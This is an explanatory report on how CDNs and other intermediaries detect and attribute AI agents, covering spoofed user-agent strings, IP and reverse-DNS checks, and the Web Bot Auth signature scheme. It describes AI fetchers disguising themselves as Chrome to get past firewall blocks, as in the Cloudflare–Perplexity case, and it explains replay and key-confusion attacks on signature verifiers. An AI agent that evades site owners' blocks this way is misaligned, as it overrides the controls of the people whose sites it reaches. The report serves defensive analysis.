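# Can network intermediaries reliably identify and attribute AI agents on the web?

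## What an intermediary can see when an AI agent visits a website

An AI agent is software in which a language model pursues a goal by choosing and carrying out actions. On the web, it mostly does what a person would do in a browser, such as opening pages, filling in forms, putting goods in a basket and paying. Many websites receive these visits through an intermediary, a company or system that carries or filters traffic. The most important kind here is the content delivery network (CDN), a network of servers that answers requests on a website's behalf and can inspect, challenge or block them. Most public figures on automated traffic come from one CDN, Cloudflare. Its staff members Weiss, Albertson and Lanfear report in *Content Independence Day, one year on* that more than 20% of the web sits behind its network. Other firms, such as HUMAN Security, specialise in detecting bots.

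Website owners already pay these companies to keep out unwanted automated visitors. Whether they can reliably identify AI agents and trace each one to someone who is responsible for it depends first on the information they receive.

### One request, step by step

Suppose a person asks an agent to buy running shoes, and the agent visits a shop whose website uses a CDN. The agent's browser looks up the shop's domain name. The shop has pointed that name at the CDN, so the browser connects to a CDN server instead of the shop's own server, called the origin server.

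The connection alone gives the CDN the visitor's IP address. The CDN can use the address to look up the visitor's network and rough location, and whether the visitor is connecting from a data centre or a household. The visitor's internet provider carries the same packets, so it has both the visitor's address and the CDN's, although a single CDN address may serve many unrelated sites.

The browser and the site next perform the handshake of Transport Layer Security (TLS), the encryption behind "https" addresses. The browser first sends a Client Hello, which lists the encryption methods, protocol versions and extensions it supports. As Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues (2026) explain in *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*, this message is unencrypted, and its contents and their order differ enough between programs to serve as a fingerprint, a set of traits from which an observer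 can infer the visitor's software. Anyone on the path can read the message, which usually also includes the site's name in plain text unless both ends support a newer extension that hides it.

After the handshake, only the two ends of the connection hold the keys, so an internet provider can see little beyond the timing and volume of encrypted packets. A forward proxy, a server that relays requests from the visitor's side, is normally no better off, because the browser gives it only the site's name and a port number, and the proxy passes along bytes it cannot decrypt. An employer that installs its own certificate on staff computers is an exception, since its proxy can then decrypt their traffic. The CDN, by contrast, is one of the two ends. It holds a certificate for the shop's domain with the shop's consent, so the browser's encrypted connection ends at the CDN. The CDN decrypts the request,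 inspects it, and either answers from a stored copy or opens a second connection to the origin server. It can read everything that passes through, including the password the agent types into the shop's login form.

The decrypted request shows the exact page requested, any cookies from earlier visits, and headers that give the preferred language, the accepted formats and, in the user-agent string, the name and version of the visiting software. Whoever controls that software can put anything in the user-agent string. A cooperative agent may add a cryptographic signature under Web Bot Auth, a draft standard for signing web requests. Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026) sorts such signals by how much choice the visitor has. A client has to send an IP address and usually has to set up a TLS session, but it can choose whether to send a user-agent string or login credentials. The server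 adds its own observations, such as the time of arrival.

The CDN can also add scripts and cookies to the site's response. Cloudflare's *Bot scores* describes an invisible script it injects to detect browsers controlled by software, and a cookie it uses to track a visitor's pattern of requests. Scripts of this kind can collect the screen resolution, fonts, plugins and other properties of the browser. Cloudflare then gives each request a score from 1, almost certainly automated, to 99, almost certainly human. Some scores come from matching the request against a database of known fingerprints, but most come from a machine-learning model that Cloudflare trains on traffic from across its network. A single shop could not build that model because it only has data on traffic to its own site.

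The agent's scrolling, typing and pointer movements happen inside the browser and reach the CDN only if a script on the page records and sends them. Otherwise, the CDN has only the requests that clicks trigger, with their order and timing. It never receives the person's instruction to the agent, the model's reasoning, or any record of what happens to the page afterwards. Cloudflare acknowledges that a server receives a request without any view of the end user behind it. It gives the example of three browsers sending requests to the same server, one operated by a person, one by an on-device assistant, and one behind a corporate proxy.

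The shop receives only what the CDN passes on. Fayolle and colleagues encountered this limit when they sent bots and agents to their own test websites, some of which were behind Cloudflare. Cloudflare stopped 61 of the 1,449 visits before they reached the researchers' servers, and for some simple scraping tools the servers logged a Cloudflare address instead of the visitor's.

### Kinds of automated visitor

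Some programs that fetch pages for AI companies are not agents. Training crawlers, such as OpenAI's GPTBot, collect text in bulk for building models. Other programs, such as OpenAI's ChatGPT-User, fetch a page when someone asks a chatbot a question. Both kinds mostly work without a browser. Fayolle and colleagues left the ordinary ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity assistants out of their tests because they typically retrieved pages with bare requests, much as the command-line download tool cURL does, and ran none of the page's scripts. The researchers call these assistants trivial to detect or block.

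An AI agent, as the term is used here, controls a full browser, so it runs scripts, accepts cookies and clicks buttons. From the CDN's side, agents differ mainly in where that browser runs.

A cloud agent's browser runs on a provider's servers. In tests by Fayolle and colleagues, ChatGPT Agent's traffic always came from the same part of Cloudflare's infrastructure in the European Union, which makes its origin easy to recognize. Skyvern and the cloud version of BrowserUse sent their traffic through residential proxies, which lend out household internet addresses, and appeared on 34 and 35 networks respectively. An IP reputation service classed only 1 to 2% of those addresses as belonging to hosting companies, so a cloud agent's traffic can look as if it comes from many private homes when judged by IP address.

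Local agents, which run in a browser on the user's own device and connection, look most like people. The agent may be an extension (Claude for Chrome), a program that controls the browser (OpenClaw), or part of the browser itself (Perplexity's Comet). The IP address is the user's, with any good reputation it has built up, the location fits, and the browser is often an ordinary copy of Chrome. If the user has already logged in to the shop, the cookies may be genuine too. The CDN therefore has to rely on subtler evidence, such as traces that the controlling software leaves in the browser or the way the visitor moves and types.

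Some agents skip the browser and call an application programming interface (API), an entry point that a company provides for other software. *Turns out Dead Internet Theory was right* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports that agents account for 70% of the commands customers use to reach the payments company Stripe's data through an API. It also reports that agents' share of monthly API calls at the brokerage firm Alpaca rose from single digits in late 2025 to 30% in early 2026. API calls run no page scripts and produce no clicks to record. An agent using an API does not look like a human visitor, but it has little need to, because APIs are built for software. Many APIs require a key that belongs to a particular customer, which is better evidence of who is responsible than any browser fingerprint could be.

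### Detection, recognition and attribution

The word "identify" often covers three different tasks. Detection is telling whether a visitor is an AI agent or a human. Recognition is telling which agent product or framework it is, such as Skyvern or BrowserUse. Attribution is tying the agent's actions to the person or company responsible for them. The literature does not use these terms consistently, and several papers use "attribution" to mean recognition, so a high score for "attributing agents" may only measure how well a method recognizes the product or framework.

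More than one party can be responsible for an agent. The operator is the company or person that runs the agent, and the user is the person whose instructions it follows. For ChatGPT Agent, the operator is OpenAI and the user is one of its customers. OpenClaw is open source and runs on the user's own machine, so the operator and the user are usually the same person.

Answering one of these questions does not answer the others. A CDN may work out that the shoe shop's visitor is Skyvern without knowing which Skyvern customer sent it. Conversely, if the agent logs in to the shopper's account, the shop knows whose account it is even if nobody has noticed that software is doing the clicking. The shop still cannot be sure that the account holder gave the agent its instructions.

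### Measures of accuracy

Researchers and vendors report how well detection works in several ways, which can give very different numbers for the same detector. In a hypothetical example, a detector examines 1,000 visitors, 100 of whom are agents.

| | Flagged as agent | Passed as human | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI agents | 90 | 10 | 100 |
| Humans | 45 | 855 | 900 |
| Total | 135 | 865 | 1,000 |

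Recall is the share of agents that the detector correctly flags: 90 of 100, or 90%. The false positive rate is the share of human visitors whom it wrongly labels as agents: 45 of 900, or 5%. Precision is the share of flagged visitors that really are agents, here 90 of 135, or about 67%. So a detector that wrongs only one human in twenty can still be wrong about a third of the visitors it flags, and the proportion gets worse as agents get rarer. The F1 score is the harmonic mean of precision and recall,

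F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall),

which comes to about 0.77 in this case, on a scale from 0 to 1. F1 leaves out the 855 humans who passed without trouble, and someone who knows only the F1 score cannot recover the false positive rate from it.

The choice of test visitors matters as much as the choice of measure. In a closed-world test, every visitor belongs to a class the classifier was trained on. A classifier trained on six agents may do very well on new visits by the same six. But if a seventh agent is released a month later, a classifier without an "unknown" option will label it as one of the six or as "human". Real websites get many visitors from outside the training classes, so a closed-world score is better read as an upper limit on real-world accuracy than as a forecast of it.

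### How much traffic is automated

On 3 June 2026 Cloudflare's chief executive, Matthew Prince, posted that bots had overtaken people on the web. Tech Times' *Bot Traffic Passes Humans Online* (2026) reports that bots made 57.5% of requests and people 42.5%. Prince had expected the crossover in 2027, and called the underlying classification "a bit messy". At the end of September, Cloudflare's *The Internet has a second audience* (2026) still put automated traffic at more than half, with AI agents as the fastest-growing part. According to Osmonbekov, the French technology group Thales puts the bot share at 53% and dates the crossover to 2023. Osmonbekov quotes an analyst who says the estimates differ because no provider has access to the whole web and there is no standard way to measure.

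These figures do not measure the number of AI agents, though people have read them that way. SiliconANGLE (2026) reported that "agentic bots" made up 57.4% of all web traffic. Even Weiss and colleagues, writing for Cloudflare, say that "agent traffic" has crossed a threshold, but the number they cite covers all non-human traffic.

One problem with the headline figure is that its source, Cloudflare Radar's public *Worldwide Overview* dashboard, shows a share of requests for HTML pages, not of visitors. One task can produce many such requests, and a researcher in IBM's *The web's top user?* gives the example of a research agent that runs some 20 searches for one question. Counting only HTML also raises the automated share, because a person who opens a page loads one HTML document and then perhaps dozens of uncounted images and scripts, while a simple scraper requests only the document. Weiss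 (2026), an analysis of Cloudflare data published outside the company's website, puts the automated share of *all* web traffic much lower, at 30.5% in the first quarter of 2026. People also remain well ahead in time spent online, as Tom's Hardware points out.

The bot traffic category is also much wider than AI agents. Cloudflare's *Bot classes* classifies any request with a bot score from 1 to 29 as bot traffic and any request scoring 30 or more as human. Bot traffic includes search-engine crawlers, price scrapers and password-guessing attacks, and agents have no class of their own. The total is a classifier's estimate, with no independent count to check it against. For example, it leaves out a local agent that scores 60, because the classifier counts that agent as human.

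Figures for AI bots alone are much smaller. *The 2025 Cloudflare Radar Year in Review* (Belson, 2025) attributes 4.2% of HTML requests in 2025 to AI bots other than Google's main crawler, which made another 4.5%. Most of that AI traffic came from crawlers. Among HUMAN Security's customers, AI-driven traffic in December 2025 was 74% training crawlers, 24% scrapers that feed live answers, and 1.7% agents and agentic browsers (HUMAN Security, *The 2026 State of AI Traffic & Cyberthreat Benchmark Report*, 2026). Akamai (2026) also found that training crawlers were the largest group on its network.

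Multiplying Belson's 4.2% by HUMAN Security's 1.7% gives about 0.07%, or seven in every 10,000 requests for HTML pages. This estimate is rough because the two companies have different customers, and one figure covers a year and the other a month. It is also out of date, since HUMAN Security measured 7,851% growth in agent traffic over 2025, though from a very low base. Still, it suggests that recognisable agents were a tiny part of automated traffic at the end of 2025. The number of unrecognised agents is harder to estimate, because a local agent that passes for its user is counted as human.

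## Self-declared identity and how it is faked

The oldest way to identify an automated visitor is to read the name it gives and then look for evidence that supports it. Websites have identified search-engine crawlers this way for decades. The large AI companies have adopted the same conventions. They publish the names their programs send, and many also publish the IP addresses those programs use.

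### What each check involves

The simplest check compares the user-agent string with a list of known names. OpenAI's training crawler puts "GPTBot" in its string, so a site can allow or block every request that contains that word. A match shows only that the sender used the name. Faking it takes one line of code, and AI companies publish the exact strings in their documentation.

A check against published address ranges is much harder to evade. OpenAI publishes a separate list for each of its crawlers, and the intermediary checks whether the connecting address is on the list for the crawler the visitor claims to be. A forger can write anything in a header but cannot easily fake the source address of a web connection, because the server sends its replies to that address and the connection fails if nothing there answers. A match shows that the request came from a machine in the vendor's range.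 To fake a match, an attacker would have to take over such a machine or get the vendor's own service to fetch the page.

Whoever checks crawlers against a vendor's IP ranges has to keep the list current, because vendors change their ranges and a site with an old list may block the real crawler. Some vendors have not always published a list. When the bot-detection company Castle reviewed AI crawlers, Anthropic offered no fixed ranges and told sites to rely on robots.txt. Anthropic later published a list, and by August 2026 the threat-monitoring company GreyNoise was checking visitors against it.

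An intermediary can use reverse DNS to check a crawler's identity without a list of its addresses. An ordinary DNS lookup turns a name into an address, and a reverse lookup turns an address into a name. Common Crawl, a non-profit web archive, states that its crawler's addresses resolve to names ending in crawl.commoncrawl.org. Whoever controls a block of addresses can enter any name in its reverse records, so a careful intermediary also looks up the name and confirms that it resolves to the same address. Only someone who controls commoncrawl.org's DNS records can make this second lookup succeed. The vendor has to keep both sets of records current, and the intermediary has to make two lookups for each new address, though it can store the result.

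Robots.txt is a text file in which a site lists, by crawler name, the pages that crawlers should leave alone. Compliance is voluntary, and the file does not verify a crawler's identity. Reading it first is a sign of a well-run crawler, but a forger can do the same with one extra request. Skipping it does not prove that a crawler is fake, either. Kim, Bock and colleagues (2025), in *Scrapers selectively respect robots.txt directives*, found that AI assistants and AI search crawlers checked the file less often than any other kind of bot.

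A site's robots.txt is also a poor guide to whether the site will serve a fetcher. Chen, Chen and Karray (2026) requested pages from 4,705 popular sites under 15 different identities in October 2026 for *Agent-Targeted Cloaking on the Web*. Among sites whose robots.txt disallowed an on-demand fetcher such as ChatGPT-User, 62% served the page anyway. Of the refusals that fetchers received, 88% came from sites whose robots.txt did not disallow them. Cloudflare and Akamai handled traffic for 49% of the sites but accounted for 75% of the refusals, which suggests that CDN settings often determine whether a fetcher is refused.

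### Agents that pass as browsers

An agent can avoid all of these checks by leaving its name out. Castle tested four agents and found that only OpenAI's identified itself. It did so through a cryptographic signature in separate headers, while its user-agent string was that of ordinary Chrome on a Mac. Skyvern presented itself as Microsoft Edge on Linux, and neither Browserbase, a service that rents out cloud browsers, nor Perplexity's Comet gave any sign of what it was. A site that read only user-agent strings would have missed all four. The agents reported Chrome 138, a version from mid-2025, so the products may have changed since.

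Chatbots that look things up on the web do this too. In *Identifying AI Web Scrapers Using Canary Tokens*, Seiden, Kim and colleagues (2026) found a way to catch them without recognizing the visitor. They built 20 websites about invented people and companies, with ten blanks on each page for details such as a home town. The server filled the blanks with a different set of details for each new combination of user-agent string and network. Two months later, the researchers asked 22 chatbots about the sites. If a chatbot repeated details that the server had shown only to "Chrome" on a certain network, its information must have come from that visit. The researchers ignored single matches, which could be coincidences.

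The researchers obtained usable answers from 18 chatbots. Six, including Grok and Qwen, repeated details that had been served to a visitor that looked like an ordinary browser. Moonshot AI's Kimi repeated details served under nine different names, most of them browser names, and the researchers infer that it rotates through a long list. Ten chatbots repeated details served to the crawlers of Google, Bing or Brave, in several cases without any public sign that the chatbot's maker used that search engine. A chatbot can therefore still get a site's content through a search index when the site blocks the chatbot's maker by name.

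Seiden and colleagues also tested what happens when a site withdraws access. They took half the sites offline and, on the rest, added a robots.txt file that disallowed all crawlers. Twelve of the 18 chatbots kept returning content from both groups, and only Duck.ai stopped completely. The other chatbots did not necessarily break the rules, because their makers or a search engine had often stored the pages before the rules existed.

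Nobody has reliably measured how often AI agents disguise themselves across the whole web. DataDome, which sells bot detection, reports in *The AI Traffic Report* that 80% of AI agents do not properly identify themselves, but any such count leaves out the agents that detection misses.

The incentive to fake an identity is easier to measure. Chen and colleagues sent requests that differed only in the user-agent string. Sites that served "Chrome" refused "ChatGPT-User" 21% of the time, compared with 0.5% for "Firefox" and 5.7% for a research bot with an unfamiliar name. Changing the same client's declared name to Chrome eliminated 61% of the refusals of AI names on a university connection and 69% on a home connection.

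Sites probably refused many of these pages because the requests did not come from OpenAI's or Anthropic's addresses. The researchers asked Anthropic's real fetcher to retrieve 180 pages that sites had denied to their imitation of it, and it obtained 77% of them. Sites blocked it on only 2%, and most of the other failures occurred because the fetcher itself declined the request. A company with a published address range therefore loses little access by declaring its identity, but a small operator that cannot prove its name gets more pages by claiming to be Chrome.

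### The dispute between Cloudflare and Perplexity

In August 2025 Cloudflare accused Perplexity, which runs an AI answer engine, of disguising its crawlers to get past blocks. In *Perplexity is using stealth, undeclared crawlers to evade website no-crawl directives*, Corral, Singhal and colleagues describe complaints from Cloudflare customers who had disallowed Perplexity in robots.txt and set firewall rules to block both of its declared programs, PerplexityBot and Perplexity-User. The customers said that Perplexity could still get their content.

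Cloudflare's staff then ran a test on newly registered domains that no search engine had indexed. They disallowed all crawlers in robots.txt and blocked Perplexity's declared programs at the firewall. When they asked Perplexity about the domains, it still gave detailed answers about their content. Corral and colleagues report that once the declared program met a block, requests arrived with the user-agent string of Chrome 124 on a Mac, from several networks and from addresses outside Perplexity's published ranges. In the same test, ChatGPT-User read robots.txt and stopped. It also stopped when the staff replaced the robots.txt rule with a block page.

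Cloudflare also said it had fingerprinted the undeclared crawler using machine learning and network signals. It reported 3 to 6 million requests a day from that crawler across tens of thousands of domains, compared with 20 to 25 million from the declared Perplexity-User. It removed Perplexity from its list of verified bots.

In *Agents or Bots?* (2025), Perplexity argued that it should not count as a crawler because it fetches a page only when a user's question calls for it and does not store the page or train on it. It added that Google's user-triggered fetchers also put the user's request ahead of robots.txt. Perplexity also disputed Cloudflare's numbers, saying that Cloudflare had mistaken traffic from Browserbase's other customers for Perplexity's. It put its own use of Browserbase at under 45,000 requests a day, for "highly specialized tasks", and complained that Cloudflare had obscured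 its method and declined to answer questions.

The test is good evidence that Perplexity obtained pages by an undeclared route, because the domains were new and unindexed and the firewall blocked its declared programs. Perplexity's reply does not mention the test domains, and its occasional use of Browserbase could explain the result as well as a secret crawler could. Perplexity's argument about user requests is not an adequate defense. Even if robots.txt does not apply to pages that users request, the site owner had also blocked Perplexity at the firewall, and returning under another name evades that block.

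The evidence for the daily total is weaker. A fingerprint identifies software, and many Browserbase customers run the same software. Castle could tell that a basic Browserbase session was automated but found nothing to tie it to Browserbase, let alone to one of its customers. If Perplexity's figure is right, Cloudflare overstated the undeclared traffic more than sixtyfold. But Perplexity's reply includes no logs, and Cloudflare's post does not give the fingerprint, so outsiders cannot check either number.

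Canary tokens would have made Cloudflare's test stronger, because the details in Perplexity's answer would have shown exactly which request had fetched the page. When Seiden and colleagues used them in spring 2026, Perplexity returned details served to PerplexityBot and Googlebot, but none served to an ordinary browser. However, they never blocked Perplexity at a firewall, and Cloudflare had seen the disguise appear after such a block.

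### Software that borrows a crawler's name

Other bots do the opposite and pose as AI companies' bots, because some sites welcome those companies. In *AI Crawler Spoofing Exposed* (2025), HUMAN Security examined two weeks of requests that used the names of 16 AI crawlers and fetchers, and judged 5.7% of them fake. DataDome made a similar count in early 2026. Kim and colleagues instead estimated the rate from the networks that requests came from. They found that most bots send nearly all their traffic from one network, so if a bot sent at least 90% of its traffic from one network, they treated requests in its name from any other network as probably fake.

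| Name used | Share judged fake | Measured by |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-User | 16.5% | HUMAN Security, July 2025 |
| MistralAI-User | 2.6% | HUMAN Security, July 2025 |
| Perplexity-User | 1.1% | HUMAN Security, July 2025 |
| PerplexityBot | 2.4% | DataDome, February 2026 |
| Baiduspider | 2.5% | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |
| Googlebot | 0.4% | Kim and colleagues, 2025 |

DataDome's and HUMAN Security's figures are hard to reconcile. DataDome counted 7.9 million fake ChatGPT-User requests but found the highest *rate* of impersonation for PerplexityBot, so the rate it found for ChatGPT-User must have been below 2.4%, a small fraction of HUMAN Security's. The companies have different customers and measured seven months apart, and they may also define "fake" differently.

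HUMAN Security found that well over 99% of the false ChatGPT-User requests came from the Microsoft cloud network that the real ones use, and anyone can rent a server there. Kim and colleagues' method would have accepted nearly all of them as genuine. Some came from addresses just outside OpenAI's published ranges, which HUMAN Security reads as a deliberate attempt to fool hurried checkers. It may be right, but its three examples all end in ".0", as addresses also do after a logging system masks their last part, so some of those requests could be genuine.

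A failed check is weak evidence of fraud. *Do AI Assistants Fetch Empty Pages More?* (Watanabe and Nakayashiki, 2026) studied four weeks of Cloudflare logs from the researchers' own website. Cloudflare failed to verify 0.4% of the requests labelled GPTBot, 51% of those labelled ChatGPT-User, 99.8% of those labelled Claude-User and all of those labelled Perplexity-User. The unverified ChatGPT-User requests came almost entirely from networks linked to OpenAI and matched the verified ones nearly one for one, so they were probably duplicate log entries. About 87% of the unverified Claude-User traffic came from clouds that Anthropic uses. Almost all the Perplexity-User traffic came from unlisted networks, and the researchers could not tell whether Perplexity or someone else had sent it.

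GreyNoise recorded a much clearer case between 28 July and 23 August 2026, when scanners used six AI crawler names from the same 824 addresses, in nearly equal volumes. Their ClaudeBot string matched Anthropic's character for character. Another name was Google-Extended, which no real crawler sends because Google created it only for use in robots.txt. The scanners requested files that hold passwords and cloud access keys. Under these six names, they never requested robots.txt, the file that Anthropic's real crawler requested most. None of the 824 addresses appeared in the vendors' published ranges, so checking addresses against those ranges would have caught every one. Blocking by network would have been laborious because the addresses were spread over 795 small blocks.

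Search Engine Journal's *Cloudflare: Machine Traffic Could Hit 1,000x Human Traffic In 5 Years* (2026) describes a similar finding on a much smaller scale by website consultant Slobodan Manic. Over 24 hours in August 2026, Cloudflare's dashboard showed about 3,000 AI crawler requests to Manic's site. Half of them, 1,510, used the name CCBot and were credited to Common Crawl. The most requested paths in the AI crawler traffic were places where careless administrators leave login keys and passwords, including configuration files for AI agents, which often contain access tokens. Hardly any requests were for articles.

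Manic could not prove impersonation because the site's Cloudflare plan did not show the IP address behind each request. A reverse DNS lookup on those addresses would have settled the question. The requests were also missing from the security log because they had triggered no rule. The target list leaves little doubt that they came from a credential scanner, but Cloudflare's dashboard had counted them as AI crawler traffic under a non-profit's name.

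DataDome's researchers tested how about 700,000 of the most visited websites respond to false agent names, and most served the page normally. Chen and colleagues found the same on the majority of popular sites. These results show that few sites check agent names, but not that the false names helped, because many of those sites admit any visitor.

### Verified status, and why local agents fall outside it

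Cloudflare does some of this checking for its customers by keeping a directory of bots and agents it has vetted. Cloudflare's *Verified bots* requires applicants for a listing to identify themselves in a way Cloudflare can confirm, through a Web Bot Auth signature, a published address list with a stable user-agent string, or reverse DNS. They must also obey robots.txt, keep to reasonable request rates, and not evade site owners' preferences or attack sites. Since 1 July 2026, Cloudflare has counted agents that sign their requests as verified; it previously kept them in a separate class.

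Operators apply through a form in Cloudflare's dashboard. According to PPC Land, submissions have grown sevenfold since 2023 and review is becoming automatic. Cloudflare can remove a service for adding addresses that others also use, or for traffic that does not match its declared purpose.

Verification confirms which service sent a request, but that service may have many users. Cloudflare separately labels agent services that a wide range of people can operate, and warns that a site may trust the company running such a service without trusting all its users. It is experimenting with a header that passes on information about the user. Site owners can still block a verified agent. Cloudflare's *Your site, your rules* announced that from 15 September 2026 new customers' sites would by default block agents on pages that show advertisements.

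Two of Cloudflare's three methods for proving identity require the operator to have its own IP addresses, and a local agent has none. A reverse lookup on a Comet visitor's address leads to the user's internet provider or employer. Perplexity could not usefully publish a list of its customers' addresses, because they change often and other people in the household share them. Even a perfect list would not show whether the agent or the person was in control, because Comet lets them take turns in the same browser. Cloud agents that use residential proxies, as Skyvern does, also lack addresses that identify their operator. The only Cloudflare method left for these agents is a signature.

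## How signed requests work and what they prove

A signature ties an agent's name to a secret key instead of a network address, so the agent can prove its name from any connection. Web Bot Auth, the draft standard for signing agents' requests, adapts HTTP Message Signatures, a general method for signing web requests. The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), an internet standards body, published that method as RFC 9421 in February 2024. Cloudflare proposed Web Bot Auth in May 2025. The current draft is *HTTP Message Signatures for automated traffic* (2026), by Meunier and Major of Cloudflare and Google.

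### Keys and signatures

The operator generates a key pair, two mathematically linked numbers. It keeps the private key secret and publishes the public key. The operator can use the private key to compute a signature for any piece of text. Anyone with the public key can check that the signature matches the text, but cannot use that key to make new signatures. A shared password would be less safe, because any site able to check the password could also use it to pose as the agent.

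The operator publishes the public key in a directory, a small file at a fixed path on its domain. To replace the key, the operator adds the new one to the directory and later removes the old one. Sites still recognise the agent because Web Bot Auth identifies it by the directory's address, not by the key.

The agent signs only a short text made up of selected parts of the request. Meunier and Major require this text to include the site's domain name or the full address of the page, along with the address of the key directory. It must also include a creation time, an expiry time, an identifier for the key and the label "web-bot-auth". The agent can also include the method (GET to fetch a page, POST to submit data), the page's path and the query (the part of an address after a question mark).

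A signature covers the body of a request, which holds whatever the agent typed into a form, only if the agent adds a digest of the body. The draft leaves the digest optional because most automated requests only fetch pages and computing a digest would force agents to hold the whole body in memory before sending it.

The agent sends the result in three headers. Signature-Agent gives the directory's location, Signature-Input lists the parts of the request that are signed and the signature's parameters, and Signature holds the signature.

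### The verifier's checks

A site can verify signatures itself, but its CDN usually does so. The verifier works through five steps:

1. It reads the three headers. If it cannot parse them, it may reject the request with an error.
2. It checks that the label is "web-bot-auth" and that the current time falls between the creation and expiry times.
3. It looks for the named key among those it has stored for that directory. If the key is missing, it fetches the directory over an encrypted connection, which confirms that the named domain supplied the file.
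4. It rebuilds the signed text from the request it received, with the covered parts in the order that Signature-Input gives.
5. It uses the public key to check the signature against that text.

In their draft, Meunier and Major distinguish three results. A request is "verified" if every check passes, "invalid" if a check fails, and "unverified" if the verifier cannot decide, for example because the directory is offline. An unverified request is not evidence of fraud, and they advise sites to treat it as if it were unsigned.

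Step 3 is risky for the verifier because the visitor chooses which address the verifier fetches. An attacker could point it at a machine inside the CDN's own network, or at a file large enough to tie it up. The draft advises verifiers to refuse private addresses and limit the size and duration of each fetch.

Small mistakes in step 4 make genuine requests fail verification. When the ticket marketplace SeatGeek built its own verifier for ChatGPT's signatures, its errors included leaving the query in the path, adding a second set of quotation marks around a header, and assuming that the covered parts always come in the same order. It found the errors by running real ChatGPT requests through Cloudflare's published code and comparing the resulting signed text with its own.

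### A signed request from ChatGPT

Willison (2025), in *ChatGPT agent’s user-agent*, published the headers of a request that ChatGPT's agent made to a test page on Willison's own website. The signature headers contained these parts:

| Part | Value | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Signature-Agent | chatgpt.com | Domain that publishes the public key |
| Covered parts | @authority, @method, @path, signature-agent | Site's domain, method, page path and the header above |
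| created | 1754340838 | 20:53:58 UTC on 4 August 2025 |
| expires | 1754344438 | One hour later |
| keyid | otMqcjr1… | Short code computed from the public key |
| nonce | _8jbGwfL… | Random value meant for one use |
| tag | web-bot-auth | Label that marks the signature's purpose |
| Signature | 1AxfqHoc… | The signature |

The request reached the site's hosting provider about two seconds after the creation time. Its key identifier matches an entry from OpenAI's directory reproduced in Castle's *How to authenticate OpenAI Operator requests using HTTP message signatures*. In that copy, the key was valid from 1 January to 8 August 2025, so the request arrived four days before the key expired. A verifier could therefore fetch the key, rebuild the text and confirm the signature.

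An impostor can write "chatgpt.com" in the Signature-Agent header, but the verifier then looks in OpenAI's key directory and doesn't find the impostor's key. If the impostor also copies OpenAI's key identifier, the verifier finds OpenAI's public key, but the signature fails verification against it.

The impostor could instead register a similar domain, publish a key there and sign correctly. The signature would be valid, but it would verify only the impostor's own domain. The trick works only on a site that trusts every valid signature or mistakes the impostor's domain for the real one.

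An impostor can also exploit a badly built verifier that keeps the keys from all directories in a single list and looks them up by identifier alone. The impostor publishes a key on its own domain, gets the verifier to store it, and then signs a request that names chatgpt.com. The verifier finds the key in its list and attributes the request to OpenAI without checking OpenAI's directory. OpenAI could not detect this or stop it by changing its keys. The draft therefore requires verifiers to look up each key by its directory address and identifier together.

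Changing a signed request invalidates the signature only if the signature covers the changed part. If someone changes the path in Willison's example, the verifier rebuilds a different text and the check fails. But ChatGPT's signature did not cover the user-agent string, the query or the body, so anyone handling the decrypted request could change those without invalidating the signature. If an agent signed a shop order the same way, that person could change the quantity or the delivery address.

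A signature that covers only the draft's minimum, the domain name and the required parameters, protects much less. Anyone who copies one such request can reuse its signature on that site with any page, method or form contents until the signature expires.

### Replay

An impostor could also resend the signed request unchanged. In Willison's example, it would pass every check above until 21:53:58. The nonce can prevent this only if the verifier records which nonces it has already accepted, which the draft makes optional. According to *Explaining Web Bot Auth* (Rijo, 2026), Cloudflare does not check for repeated nonces and suggests that signatures expire after about a minute. ChatGPT's signature lasted about an hour, within the draft's recommended maximum of 24 hours.

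Copying a signed request is harder than copying a name, because encryption hides the headers in transit. Only a party that handles the decrypted request, such as a CDN or a proxy that decrypts traffic on the agent's side, can copy it. Hoyland and Patton, in *Replay attacks on HTTP Signatures*, show that remembering nonces and rejecting repeats stops replays by the proxy but not by every CDN. If a site uses two CDNs, a dishonest one can forward a request to the other, which accepts it as new because it has never received that nonce.

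Hoyland and Patton propose binding each signature to the encrypted connection that carries it. The agent and the server would each derive a random string from their connection, and the agent would include it in the signed text. If someone replayed the request over another connection, the server would derive a different string and the check would fail. Honest proxies that decrypt traffic also create a new connection, so signatures from agents behind them would fail too. *Re: Binding HTTP signatures (RFC 9421) to TLS*, a reply on an IETF mailing list, notes that the working group favoured RFC 9421 partly because it works well with proxies, and suggests making the binding optional.

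Replay probably matters little when an agent is reading public pages, since the copier gains only a page. Anyone who can copy the signature can usually also copy the login cookies in the same request, which are often more valuable. Replay is more serious when sites charge for access. Hoyland and Patton give the example of a site that charges bots $0.02 per request, where a dishonest cloud provider could run up a bot's bill. Cloudflare began a private test of charges for crawlers in July 2025, on the same day it added signatures to its verified bots programme.

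### What a valid signature proves

A valid signature proves that someone who held a private key signed the covered parts of the request, and that the named domain listed the matching public key when the verifier last fetched the directory. It does not prove that the signer sent the request. The signer also sets the creation time, so an operator could make a long-lived signature and hand it to someone else. Meunier and Major warn against this, but a verifier could not detect it directly.

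The signature on Willison's request is strong evidence that the visitor was using OpenAI's service. It lets the site recognize the agent and, if the site knows that OpenAI owns chatgpt.com, attribute the request to the operator but no further.

The signature does not identify the user. Cloudflare's *Bot Information for ChatGPT agent* classes the agent's access as "intermediary", which means end users can control it. Akamai describes Web Bot Auth as proof of where a request comes from and leaves identifying who is behind it to other protocols.

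The required fields also do not name the model that chose the agent's actions or show whether a model chose them at all. A remote browser can sign every request it sends, whether a model, a fixed script or a person triggered it.

A signature does not guarantee honesty or good intent. In the headers that Willison published, the user-agent string was for Chrome on a Mac, but another header gave the platform as Linux. The signature was still valid because it covered neither header. Anyone with a domain can publish a key and sign correctly, and an operator that gets a bad reputation can switch to a new domain. The draft mentions this but includes nothing to prevent it.

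### Stolen keys, shared keys and unsigned requests

Anyone who steals an operator's private key can sign requests as that operator from anywhere. The operator's only remedy is to remove the public key from its directory, because Web Bot Auth has no way to notify verifiers that a key is compromised. Each verifier keeps accepting the key until it refreshes its stored copy of the directory. The sample directory in the draft lets verifiers keep a copy for 86,400 seconds, so the thief could keep using the key for up to a day after the operator removes it.

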